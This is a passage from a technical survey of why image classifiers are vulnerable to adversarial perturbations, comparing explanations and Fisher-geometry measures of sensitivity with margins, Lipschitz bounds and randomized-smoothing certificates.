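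Zhang and colleagues also use an even weaker method, which estimates the Fisher norm as the largest value of uᵀGu over randomly chosen directions u. This can only underestimate the norm, and the error is large in high dimensions because a random direction is almost perpendicular to the sensitive one. When they have access to gradients, they avoid most of this problem by searching in the K-dimensional space of the small matrix. Without gradients, they search in input space, using finite differences of the network's log-probabilities. For a ResNet-18 (a standard convolutional network) on CIFAR-100, the estimate was 0.0032 without gradients and 0.73 with them. On a set of medical images, it was 0.0056 without gradients and about a thousand times larger, 5.95, with them.

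Even with gradients, estimating the Fisher norm is slow. In the reported timings on CIFAR-100, it took 3.2 times as long as a 20-step PGD attack on a ResNet-18, and 1.3 times as long on a vision transformer.

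## Why classifiers are brittle and what Fisher geometry adds to the explanation

The perturbation that made the classifier label the panda a gibbon was about as small as an 8-bit image file can store. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why such a small change is enough. Most do not use information geometry and are based instead on the near-linear behaviour of networks, the patterns they learn from data, the number of input dimensions, or a shortage of training images. Going through these first makes it easier to see what the geometric accounts add.

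### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations because they are too linear, though others had earlier guessed that extreme nonlinearity was the cause. If a linear classifier computes a score w·x from n inputs, a perturbation η changes the score by w·η. When no input may change by more than ε, an attacker can raise the score most by moving each input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. This raises the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|, or εmn if the weights have average absolute value m. For fixed ε and m, the change in score therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

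A CIFAR-10 image has n = 3,072 input values. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01 and that ε is 8/255. The worst-case shift in the logit difference is then 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the signs of the changes are random, their effects mostly cancel, and the shift has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01 × 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst-case shift is about 55 times this standard deviation. Starting from the decision boundary, it raises the probability of one class from 0.50 to 0.72, while a typical random perturbation changes that probability by less than half a percentage point.

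This explains why random noise does little harm and why training on it gives little protection. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network (one built from piecewise-linear units) that misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Training with random changes of ±ε to each pixel left the error at 86.2%, whereas training on FGSM images cut it to 17.9%. Linear models were just as fragile, with the error of a logistic regression that separated 3s from 7s rising from 1.6% to 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25, a visible change that still leaves the digits readable.

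The size of the effect depends on how the weights are spread. Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) point out in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* that, for a weight vector of fixed Euclidean length, Σ|wᵢ| can be anything from that length to √n times that length. The length in the example above is 0.55. If a weight vector of the same length were concentrated on a single pixel, the worst-case shift would fall from 0.96 to 0.017. The Fisher norm on the decision boundary would still be ¼‖w‖², or 0.077, because it measures sensitivity to Euclidean steps. It therefore cannot distinguish the two classifiers, although one is 55 times as sensitive as the other to an ℓ∞ attack.

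It is less clear whether the linear argument carries over to deep networks. Networks with ReLU units are linear on each of many small regions of input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested whether an image and its adversarial counterpart share a region, and reports that the line between them crosses many regions and that FGSM directions cross more than random directions do. It concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. That seems too strong, since the network's output along the line can be almost linear even if it is made of many short linear pieces.

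There are better objections to the linearity explanation. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, note that some adversarial examples violate local linearity and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed instead that the decision boundary tilts so that it passes close to the data along directions in which the data hardly vary. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites their arguments against treating linearity as a sufficient explanation. The arithmetic of accumulated effects still holds, but it takes the weights as given and does not explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit.

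### Patterns that predict the label but break easily

Ilyas and colleagues look for the cause in the data. They call any real-valued function of the image a feature. In a two-class problem with labels y = ±1, a feature f is useful if it correlates with the label, so that E[y f(x)] is positive. It is robust if the correlation stays positive after the worst allowed perturbation of each image. A faint texture that usually accompanies cats is useful but not robust if an attacker can erase or reverse it. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not penalize a network for relying on such a texture.

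To test whether adversarial perturbations contain features of this kind, they built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image they chose a new target class, then ran 100 steps of PGD in an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 to make the network assign the image to that class.
3. They stored the perturbed image with the target class as its label. A picture that a person sees as a dog might now have the label "cat".
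4. They trained a new network on these images and tested it on the original, unperturbed test set with its correct labels.

They did this with random target classes and again with a fixed rule that replaced each class with the next one in the list. They also repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of ImageNet's animal classes into nine larger ones.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
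|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, next class as label | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most convincing because, under the fixed rule, everything a person can see in the training images predicts the wrong class. A network that learned only from visible content would label dogs with the next class in the list and score close to zero on the test set. With random labels, a little visible information can leak into the perturbations. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, test accuracy was 25.2% with random labels and 5.8% with the fixed rule.

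Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment and got 62.0% and 33.4%. The main finding holds up, but they show that some adversarial examples do not work this way. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and averaged their outputs. For each successful attack, they measured how far it moved this averaged output, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric relative of the KL divergence. They divided the result by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes to get a score. A score near one means the other networks also respond as if the image had changed class, while a score near zero means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

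For an ordinary ResNet-50, 39.6% of successful attacks at an ℓ∞ radius of 3/255 scored below 0.1, compared with 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The feature account therefore covers nearly all successful attacks at the standard radius but misses many of those at smaller radii. The larger ball still contains the bugs, but PGD reaches other perturbations. When Crawford and colleagues built the relabelled training sets from perturbations designed not to transfer to the other networks, test accuracy was about chance, at 11.3% with random labels and 7.8% with the fixed rule.

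The results of Crawford and colleagues count more strongly against a second claim by Ilyas and colleagues, that vulnerability is mainly a property of the dataset. Ilyas and colleagues based this claim on a "robust" version of CIFAR-10, which kept only the features that an adversarially trained network used. Ordinary training on this set gave 21.85% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, compared with 0.0% for ordinary training on the original images and 70.90% for adversarial training. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, which used ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, a network trained on the robust set had only 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for adversarial training. More than 90% of the successful attacks on it scored above 0.1, so they mostly manipulated features rather than quirks of that one network. The network had learned non-robust features even though the dataset was meant to exclude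 them, so what a network learns evidently depends on the training method as well as the data.

Two papers from 2025 offer superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, as an explanation for brittleness. The internal directions for different concepts then cannot all be perpendicular, so a push along one also activates others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show in synthetic settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that it may be the main cause. In their toy models, changing superposition changed robustness and vice versa. In a ResNet-18 they tested only one direction, finding that adversarial training changes superposition. That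 result fits their hypothesis, but adversarial training also changes much else in a network, so the result does not show that superposition causes the brittleness of real image classifiers.

### Too many dimensions or too few images

The geometry of high-dimensional spaces seems to make adversarial examples unavoidable. On a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, almost all points lie very close to any given equator. Suppose data is spread evenly over this sphere and a classifier errs on 1% of it. If the errors form a cap around a pole, a random point is on average only about 0.042 from the nearest error, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. A cap is the best case for the classifier because, by an isoperimetric inequality, any other set of errors with the same area is at least as close on average.

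Justin Gilmer and colleagues studied this kind of problem in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018). According to Ilyas and colleagues, such work shows that for certain data distributions every possible decision boundary lies close to a large share of the inputs. They object that this can't fully explain brittleness on standard datasets, because people have trained reasonably robust classifiers on them. The objection has become stronger since 2019, because a network that keeps 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 shows that high dimension does not make adversarial examples unavoidable at that size for most of those images. How far the theorem applies depends on how the data are spread, and photographs don't fill a sphere evenly.

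More recent theory applies the argument to networks instead of data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) studies convolutional networks with random weights, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) concerns convolutional networks in general. These results suggest that networks are fragile by default, and that training would have to remove this fragility. They cannot explain why ordinary training fails to remove it, because a trained network's weights are far from random.

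*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* explains brittleness by the dimension of a network's "perceptual manifolds", roughly the sets of inputs that the network assigns to a class, rather than by the number of pixels. If these sets have far more dimensions than the corresponding human categories, they can easily include images that look like something else to a person. The paper proposes lowering this dimension as a remedy. Unlike the number of pixels, which is the same for robust and fragile networks, this dimension can differ from one network to another.

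Another proposed cause of brittleness is a shortage of data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018), as summarised by Ilyas and colleagues, describe a problem with d input dimensions in which one example is enough to learn an accurate classifier, but a robust one requires on the order of √d examples. For d = 3,072, √d is about 55. A shortage of data cannot be the only cause, because the relabelling experiment shows that the perturbations contain patterns that hold on new images. But this explanation is compatible with the one based on non-robust features. Robust training discards those features, which leaves less information in each image, so it should need more images.

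### What the submersion theorem proves

Zhao and colleagues argue that the network is vulnerable partly because it does not "compress" the leading eigenvector of the input Fisher matrix G.

A direction at an image x is vertical if its length under G is zero, and horizontal if it is perpendicular to every vertical direction. CIFAR-10 has at least 3,063 independent vertical directions and at most nine horizontal ones at each image. A smooth map is a submersion if it reaches every point of the output space and its derivative reaches every direction there. If it also preserves the lengths of horizontal vectors, it is a Riemannian submersion. Zhao and colleagues call a perturbation optimal if the network preserves length along the shortest path that starts in that direction.

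Their theorem states that a small enough step along the leading eigenvector of G is optimal if the network is smooth and the matrix J_f J_fᵀ is invertible, where J_f contains the derivatives of the K class probabilities with respect to the input. The proof is short. The leading eigenvector is horizontal because its eigenvalue is positive. The network preserves horizontal lengths by definition, so it does not compress this step.

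The assumptions need some correction. ReLU networks are smooth only away from their kinks. The matrix J_f J_fᵀ is never invertible as defined, because the probabilities sum to one, so the rows of J_f sum to zero. Leaving out one of the K probabilities solves this, provided that the remaining K − 1 can change independently at x. Zhao and colleagues also argue that the network reaches every output because the output space has fewer dimensions than the input space. A network with a constant output is a counterexample, but small steps only require the network to reach every output near the current one, and the corrected invertibility assumption guarantees this.

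Even after these repairs, the theorem does not explain why the leading eigenvalue is large. The pullback metric defines the length of an input change as the length of the resulting output change, so the two are equal for any network. Adversarial examples depend on the ratio of output length to Euclidean length in pixels, and the theorem shows only that this ratio is above zero.

The logistic classifier from the previous section, with weights (3, 4), has a Fisher norm of 6.25 on the decision boundary. With weights (0.003, 0.004), the norm is a million times smaller, and an attacker would have to change the input enormously to move the output noticeably. By the theorem, the sensitive direction is optimal for both classifiers. With ten classes, the theorem would also apply to every eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue, so it does not single out the leading one. The reason to attack along the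 leading eigenvector is the simpler one given earlier, that it maximises δᵀGδ for a fixed Euclidean length.

Zhao and colleagues present their result as a generalisation of the linear explanation. Because their attack also works on networks with smooth activation functions, they conclude that linearity may not be sufficient for vulnerability. The attack's success could show at most that piecewise linearity is not necessary. A smooth network can be almost linear over the short distance an attacker covers, so the experiment is weak evidence against Goodfellow's argument.

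### Leaves of constant output

G describes the network only at a single point, not how the sensitive and insensitive directions at neighbouring points fit together. The surfaces of constant output that Tron and colleagues describe form a foliation, meaning that they divide the space into leaves, like the pages of a book. The vertical directions at a point, which make up the kernel of the metric, are tangent to the leaf through that point.

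For a linear two-class classifier, the leaves are parallel flat sheets perpendicular to the weight vector, so the sensitive direction is the same everywhere. A nonlinear classifier has curved leaves, and its sensitive direction changes from point to point.

Tron and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained on XOR, a two-input task in which the corners (0,0) and (1,1) of a square belong to one class and (0,1) and (1,0) to the other. Each leaf is a curve that runs at right angles to the gradient of the output, so where the gradient is (J₁, J₂), the leaf has direction (J₂, −J₁). The gradient is zero at a singular point near the centre of the square, and the leaves bend most sharply around that point.

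A simple formula with the same pattern, h = 100u₁u₂, shows how much the bending can matter. Here h is the logit difference, and u₁ and u₂ are the inputs measured from the centre of the square. At the point (0.2, 0.1), h is 2 and falls fastest in the direction −(0.1, 0.2). A straight step of length 0.2 in this direction lowers h to −0.87. If the attacker stops halfway and recomputes the gradient, the sensitive direction has turned by about 23 degrees. A second step of length 0.1 in the new direction lowers h to −1.32, although it ends slightly closer to the starting point than the straight step does.

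Close to the centre, a straight step can pass through the singular region and end up near the opposite corner, which has the same label as the starting corner. Tron and colleagues use the bending to build a two-step attack. In their tests, it fools the classifier on more images than a single step of the same total size.

They express the correction with the Riemann curvature tensor R, which measures how a space differs from a flat one. In suitable coordinates, after a first step v, the squared length of a second step w is approximately

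‖w‖² + ⅓ wᵀR_v w,

where R_v combines the curvature tensor with the first step. Care is needed in interpreting this formula. Apart from the insensitive directions, the pullback metric is a copy of the metric on the output distributions, and these form part of a sphere of radius 2. Its intrinsic curvature is therefore the same for every network. With two classes the sphere reduces to an arc, which has no intrinsic curvature at all, so in the XOR example Tron and colleagues instead measure how fast the perpendicular to the leaf rotates. What differs between networks is how their leaves bend in pixel space.

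Tron and colleagues also describe a second, "transverse" foliation whose leaves follow the sensitive directions, but it may not exist when there are more than two classes. With two classes there is only one sensitive direction at each point, and these directions always join up into curves. With ten classes there can be nine, and there are generally no nine-dimensional surfaces tangent to all nine at every point. The leaves of constant output do not have this problem as long as the network is smooth and G has constant rank.

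The leaves show which way an attacker should move and how soon the best direction changes. But we can learn little about brittleness from their dimension, because any smooth ten-class CIFAR-10 classifier, including the most robust one on the leaderboard, has leaves of at least 3,063 dimensions.

### Where a trained network stretches its input space

The eigenvalues of G also vary across input space. Nayebi and Ganguli took pairs of MNIST digits that a network classified with high confidence, such as a 1 and a 7, and gradually blended one image into the other. At each point of the blend they computed √(dxᵀG dx), the Fisher length of a small step dx. It was small near both digits and rose sharply where the prediction changed. They concluded that trained networks contract input space in the middle of a class and expand it near a decision boundary. Poole and colleagues (2016) had found that random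 networks instead either expand the space everywhere or contract it everywhere, depending on the variance of their weights.

The plots cover four pairs of digits and small fully connected networks, and blended digits are not natural images. Still, any confident classifier must show some such pattern. Suppose it gives one image a 99% probability of being a 1 and a 1% probability of being a 7, and gives another image the reverse. The Fisher–Rao distance between these outputs is 2.74. The output must move at least this far along any path between the images, so if it barely moves near the ends, it must move quickly in the middle.

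Separating the classes requires only mild expansion. If the two images are 10 units of Euclidean distance apart, an even spread would give an output distance of 0.274 per unit, or a Fisher norm of about 0.075 if no other direction were more sensitive. The boundary would then be 5 units from either image, ten times the usual ℓ2 radius for CIFAR-10. A classifier can therefore be accurate and confident without being brittle. This does not explain why networks respond much more strongly in directions that do not lead towards an image of another class.

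Nayebi and Ganguli also trained networks to saturate, which made the output flatter within each class and the transitions between classes sharper. They attribute the networks' robustness to this flatness, but flat outputs can also keep gradient-based attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

### Why training makes some directions sensitive

The Fisher metric shows precisely where a network is sensitive, but none of the three geometric accounts explains why training makes it so sensitive, and to that extent they only redescribe brittleness. A simple model by Ilyas and colleagues, which combines geometry with their account of features, provides the most useful link to a cause.

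Ilyas and colleagues model two classes as Gaussian distributions with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance matrix Σ. The best classifier measures the distance between inputs relative to how much the data vary in each direction, while the attacker's limit is a Euclidean distance. They prove that vulnerability depends on the mismatch between these two distances. If the total variance is fixed, the damage is smallest when the data vary equally in all directions.

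An example with two independent inputs shows the effect. The first input has a mean of ±1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has a mean of ±0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both predict the class equally well, but the second does so on a scale ten times smaller. The most accurate classifier has the logit difference h = 2x₁ + 20x₂.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Fisher norm on the boundary | Accuracy under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.2 |
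|---|---|---|---|
| First input only | 84.1% | 1 | 78.8% |
| Both inputs | 92.1% | 101 | 49.7% |

Using the second input raises clean accuracy by eight points and multiplies the Fisher norm by 101. Training for accuracy alone therefore favours the second classifier, which an attacker can fool with a small step along x₂. G correctly identifies this direction, but its eigenvalue there is large because of the data and the training objective. Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundary also comes close to the data along a direction of low variance, but they attribute this to overfitting, which is absent here.

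Ilyas and colleagues show that adversarial training in the Gaussian model makes the classifier behave as if the data had extra variance in every direction. This hardly changes the weight on the first input but greatly reduces the weight on the second. They describe this as a preference that people impose on the classifier, since nothing in the data favours Euclidean distance.

The model does not account for the bugs that Crawford and colleagues found. In a real network, a large eigenvalue of G might come from a non-robust feature or from a quirk of that network, and G looks the same in either case. Comparing the leading eigenvectors of G at the same image across several independently trained networks could help distinguish the two causes, because a shared feature should make the eigenvectors point in similar directions.

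## How sensitivity, confidence and distance to the decision boundary come apart

A small Fisher norm often doesn't mean that the decision boundary is far away, mainly because G also depends on how confident the classifier is.

### A small Fisher norm one unit from the boundary

The earlier logistic classifier with weights w = (3, 4) has a weight vector of length 5. At an input where the logit difference h is 5, the margin, or distance to the boundary, is therefore 5/5 = 1. The predicted class has a probability of 0.9933, so p(1 − p) is only 0.00665 and the Fisher norm is 25 × 0.00665 = 0.166. On the boundary, the Fisher norm is 6.25. The weights are the same at both inputs, so the difference in Fisher norm is entirely due to confidence.

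Now let an attacker move straight towards the boundary:

| ε | Fisher norm at the end of the step | Estimated KL | Exact KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.272 | 0.0008 | 0.0010 |
| 0.5 | 1.753 | 0.021 | 0.055 |
| 1.0 | 6.250 | 0.083 | 0.653 |

At ε = 1 the attacker reaches the boundary, and the quadratic estimate is only about an eighth of the true divergence, because it uses the Fisher norm at the start of the step and the norm rises 38-fold by the end. In the earlier worked example, the estimate was too high because the step started on the boundary and moved away from it. Attackers usually start from a confident prediction and move towards an uncertain one, so the estimate tends to understate the damage they can do.

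*Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) similarly objects that Fisher information captures a feature's sensitivity only near the input distribution. It instead defines robustness by the worst-case change to that distribution.

### Multiplying the logits by ten

Multiplying all the logits of this classifier by a positive constant changes no label, so the decision boundary, the margins and the exact worst-case accuracy at every ε all stay the same. The geometric measures do change:

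| Logits multiplied by | Probability of predicted class | Margin | Fisher norm | Fisher–Rao distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.622 | 1 | 0.059 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.924 | 1 | 0.438 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 1 | 0.166 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 0.99995 | 1 | 0.0045 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 1 − 2×10⁻²² | 1 | 5×10⁻¹⁹ | 1.57 |

Zhang and colleagues derive an approximation for confident outputs that explains why the Fisher norm collapses. If g is the gap between the top two logits and the other logits are much lower, the Fisher norm is about e^(−g) ‖∇g‖². Multiplying the logits by ten makes ‖∇g‖² 100 times larger, but it also raises g from 5 to 50, which shrinks e^(−g) by a factor of e⁴⁵, or about 3.5×10¹⁹.

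Zhang and colleagues see this dependence on confidence as an advantage over measures that use only the Jacobian. They take a small Fisher norm at a confident output to indicate a stable and robust region. The last row of the table is a counterexample, because an attacker still needs to move the input by only one unit.

A large Fisher norm is more informative about the margin than a small one, at least for linear two-class models. In these models the Fisher norm equals (h/m)² p(1 − p), where m is the margin. For a given m it is at most about 0.44/m², whatever the scale of the logits, so a Fisher norm of 6.25 implies a margin of at most 0.27. Nonlinear models have no such limit. With a single input x and h = 2 + tanh(10x), the Fisher norm at x = 0 is 10.5, but h never falls below 1, so no perturbation changes the label.

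The Fisher–Rao distance to the boundary, by contrast, rises from 1.41 towards an upper limit of π/2 as the logits grow. *Adversarial attacks on neural networks through canonical Riemannian foliations* (2022) derives the Fisher metric for a single probability p as 1/(p(1 − p)). A small change dp therefore has length dp/√(p(1 − p)), and integrating this from p = ½ to p = 1 gives π/2.

The Fisher–Rao distance from an output to a tie depends only on the output probabilities, so it reflects confidence alone. With weights (3000, 4000) and logit h = 5, the margin in input space is 0.001, but the Fisher–Rao distance is still 1.41. The Fisher norm does not separate robustness from confidence either, because it combines confidence with the slope of the logits.

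The same issue affects a two-class Gaussian example by Picot and colleagues, in which the error rates, with and without an attack, depend on the direction of the weight vector but not on its length. The direction with the best clean accuracy scores 78.4% on clean inputs and 18.3% under an ℓ2 attack of size 0.1. The direction with the best accuracy under attack scores 60.8% and 30.9%. Picot and colleagues conclude that the second classifier is more robust because its output is much flatter. But multiplying its weights by 100 would make the output far steeper at the boundary without changing either accuracy, so the better accuracy under attack comes from the direction of the weights rather than the flatness of the output.

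### Networks that saturate

A classifier is saturated when it is so confident that small input changes hardly affect its output probabilities. Nayebi and Ganguli deliberately induced saturation by adding a penalty at every layer, including the one that computes the logits, to push the units into the flat parts of their activation functions. On MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.25, their saturated sigmoid network kept 94.4% accuracy, while an ordinary one fell to 0%. A saturated convolutional network kept 98.5%, compared with 5.6% for an ordinary one. Iterative attacks also often failed, in the most extreme case after 30 million steps.

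Brendel and Bethge (2017) re-examined this defence in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks with the same penalty and reproduced the apparent robustness. Under FGSM, their sigmoid network had 96.6% accuracy and their ReLU network had 98.0%. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network. For 97.9% of the images the whole gradient was zero, so FGSM returned the image unchanged.

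They then made the sigmoid units slightly less steep, which barely changes the activations but makes the gradients usable. They computed the FGSM perturbations on the softened network and applied the perturbed images to the original, whose accuracy fell to 1.7%. For the ReLU network, they only had to scale down the final layer's activations before computing the gradient, and accuracy fell to 8.4%. This reverses the logit-scaling example, since shrinking the logits restores the gradient without moving the decision boundary.

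Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that Nayebi and Ganguli's networks would fail in the same way. Their result still shows that this kind of training can produce gradient masking in networks that have almost no robustness.

In the ReLU network, the softmax was saturated, which made the matrix C in G = JᵀCJ almost zero. Saturated hidden units instead shrink the Jacobian J, so a small Jacobian at one input is no better evidence of robustness than a small Fisher norm.

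### The link to Lipschitz bounds

If the logits have Lipschitz constant L over a region, moving from one input in the region to another changes them by at most L times the Euclidean distance between the inputs. For a smooth network and a ball of inputs, the smallest such L is the largest value of ‖J‖ in the ball.

The upper limit on the Fisher norm given earlier links it to this constant. For any direction v of length one,

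vᵀGv = (Jv)ᵀC(Jv) ≤ ‖C‖ · ‖J‖²,

where ‖C‖ is the largest eigenvalue of C. Gershgorin's theorem limits this eigenvalue. Every eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix lies within some row's "radius" of that row's diagonal entry, where the radius is the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in the row. In row k of C, the diagonal entry and the radius are both pₖ(1 − pₖ). No eigenvalue can therefore exceed twice the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ), which gives

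λ_max(G) ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖² ≤ 2 maxₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) · L².

Zhang and colleagues' Theorem 3 omits a factor of 2 from the limit, and the earlier worked example showed that the limit fails without it. In the simplest case, a single input t with logits (t, −t), the Fisher norm at t = 0 is 1, while the printed limit is 0.5.

The error also arises with more than two classes. With ten equally likely classes, ‖C‖ is 0.1, while the largest pₖ(1 − pₖ) is 0.09. ‖C‖ is larger than every pₖ(1 − pₖ) for any softmax output, though whether the printed limit fails also depends on J. The missing factor does not affect the paper's theoretical ranking of architectures, which compares only limits on ‖J‖.

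Even the corrected inequality guarantees only that a small Jacobian gives a small Fisher norm, not the reverse. For example, multiplying the logits by ten makes ‖J‖² a hundred times larger while the Fisher norm falls almost to zero.

### What a guarantee would need

Turning sensitivity into a norm-ball guarantee requires knowing how far the output is from a tie between classes and how far it can move while the input stays inside the ball. Shi-Garrier, Bouaynaya and Delahaye (2024) give such a condition in *Adversarial Robustness with Partial Isometry*. They define a radius as the Fisher–Rao distance from the current output to the nearest output with a different predicted class. If every input in the Euclidean ball lies within that radius of the original input under the pullback metric, the predicted class cannot change inside the ball.

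The sphere gives this radius in closed form. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest class probabilities, the distance to the nearest tie is

τ = 2 arcsin((√p₁ − √p₂)/√2).

The attacker can reach any point in the ball by a straight line from x. Along a line in direction v, with ‖v‖ = 1, the output travels a Fisher length of

∫₀^ε √(vᵀG(x + tv)v) dt.

If this length is less than τ for every direction v, the output cannot reach a tie. A simpler but stricter condition is ε√Λ < τ, where Λ is the largest Fisher norm in the ball.

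Shi-Garrier and colleagues find the full condition intractable and replace it with one that uses G only at x. They acknowledge that this version does not guarantee robustness for an arbitrary radius. In the logistic example at h = 5, τ is 1.41 and the square root of the Fisher norm is 0.408, so the condition at x alone would allow a radius of 3.45, although the margin is only 1. Multiplying the logits by ten would increase the allowed radius to about 2.3 billion. The stricter condition, which uses the largest Fisher norm in the ball, guarantees a radius of about 0.71 for the original classifier. Integrating along the path gives the full margin of 1.

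They also replace τ with the distance from the output to the centre of the simplex, where all classes are equally likely. This distance is easy to compute, but it is an upper bound on τ, and a guarantee requires a lower bound. For a nearly certain output over ten classes, the distance is 2.50, while τ is 1.57.

A Lipschitz constant L can instead be used to guarantee the label. Since ‖C‖ is at most ½, the Fisher–Rao condition becomes ε < √2τ/L. A more direct argument uses the gap g between the top two logits. This gap can shrink by at most √2Lε, so the label is safe if ε < g/(√2L). The direct radius is never smaller than the Fisher–Rao radius, because τ is at most g/2. In the logistic example, the direct radius is 1 and the Fisher–Rao radius is 0.56. When the logits grow tenfold, the direct radius stays at 1, because g and L grow by the same factor, but the Fisher–Rao radius falls to 0.06.

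The Fisher metric would therefore improve on an ordinary Lipschitz guarantee only if one tracked how G varies across the ball, which is hard for a deep network. Zhang and colleagues bound ‖J‖ by multiplying bounds for the separate layers, but such products quickly become too large to be useful. With sixteen layers that could each double a perturbation, the product is already 65,536.

### Several directions and degrees of change

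The metric still contains information that a margin does not, because G has an eigenvalue for every direction.

Two classifiers each take two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and choose among three classes, A, B and C. In both, A has a fixed logit of 2. In the first, B has the logit x₁ and C has the logit x₂. In the second, B and C both have the logit x₁. At the origin, both classifiers give A a probability of 0.787 and have a margin of 2, so a norm-ball test there cannot distinguish them.

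| Classifier | Margin | Eigenvalues of G | Sum of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals depend on different inputs | 2 | 0.107 and 0.084 | 0.190 |
| Rivals depend on the same input | 2 | 0.168 and 0 | 0.168 |

The second classifier is more sensitive to a small worst-case step, but it does not respond to x₂ at all. For small random steps, the average KL divergence is proportional to the sum of the eigenvalues. This sum is larger for the first classifier, so its output moves more on average. An engineer concerned about sensor noise might therefore prefer the second classifier.

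The relative sizes of the eigenvalues also depend on confidence. If the logits of two rival classes differ by 1, multiplying all the logits by ten makes the lower one about 22,000 times less likely than the other, and its direction practically disappears from G. The singular values of J, which measure how strongly the logits respond in each direction, all grow by the same factor, so their relative sizes stay the same. Nayebi and Ganguli used them to count sensitive directions between pairs of digits. Several singular values rose where the prediction changed in ordinary networks, but only one did in saturated networks. They suggested that this makes an attack harder, though an attacker needs only one such direction.

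Fisher length also limits how much the output probabilities can change. If the output's path has a Fisher length of at most 0.4 along every straight path in the ball, no class probability can change by more than sin(0.2), or about 0.2. A doctor who acts on a predicted risk of 30% might care about this limit even if the label never changes.

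## Certificates from divergences between noise distributions

The divergences in the previous sections compare the network's class predictions at x and x + δ. Randomized smoothing and related methods instead add random noise to the input and compare two noise distributions, one centred on the clean image and one on the perturbed image. This comparison does not involve the network, so these methods do not need to track how the network's sensitivity varies across a norm ball. However, the guarantee applies to a noise-averaged version of the network, not to the original.

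### How randomized smoothing certifies an image

The standard method comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be any classifier that assigns a label to an image. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often to noisy copies of x:

g(x) = argmax_c P(f(x + η) = c), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise on each input value. For a neural network these probabilities have no usable formula, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

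1. Run 100 noisy copies of the image through f and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. Turn the count into a lower confidence bound p on the candidate's probability, with at most a 0.1% chance that p is too high.
4. If p is above ½, return the candidate with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

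For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.282 and the radius is 0.641. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies get the candidate label, the confidence bound is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.632, so sampling error reduces the radius by only about 1%.

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 0.5 × √3,072, or about 27.7, which is 43 times the certified radius. An ordinary network would classify such noisy images poorly, so Cohen and colleagues train f on images with noise from the same distribution.

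For the earlier logistic classifier, at the input with h = 5 and a margin of 1, noisy copies with σ = 0.5 keep their label with probability Φ(2) = 0.977. The certified radius is therefore 0.5 × 2 = 1, which equals the margin. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius equals the margin for every two-class linear classifier and every σ, if the probability is known exactly. Multiplying the logits by ten changes no labels, so it does not change the radius. Saturation therefore cannot inflate this certificate, although it can distort the Fisher norm.

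### The Fisher metric of Gaussian noise

The noisy images centred on μ form a family of distributions with one parameter vector, μ. The gradient of the log-density of a noisy image z with respect to μ is (z − μ)/σ². Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself gives the Fisher matrix of the family:

σ²I/σ⁴ = I/σ².

This matrix is the same at every image, so the Fisher–Rao distance within the family is ‖δ‖/σ, and a ball of radius r in this geometry is an ℓ2 ball of radius rσ. The KL divergence between the two noise distributions is exactly ‖δ‖²/(2σ²), with no higher-order terms.

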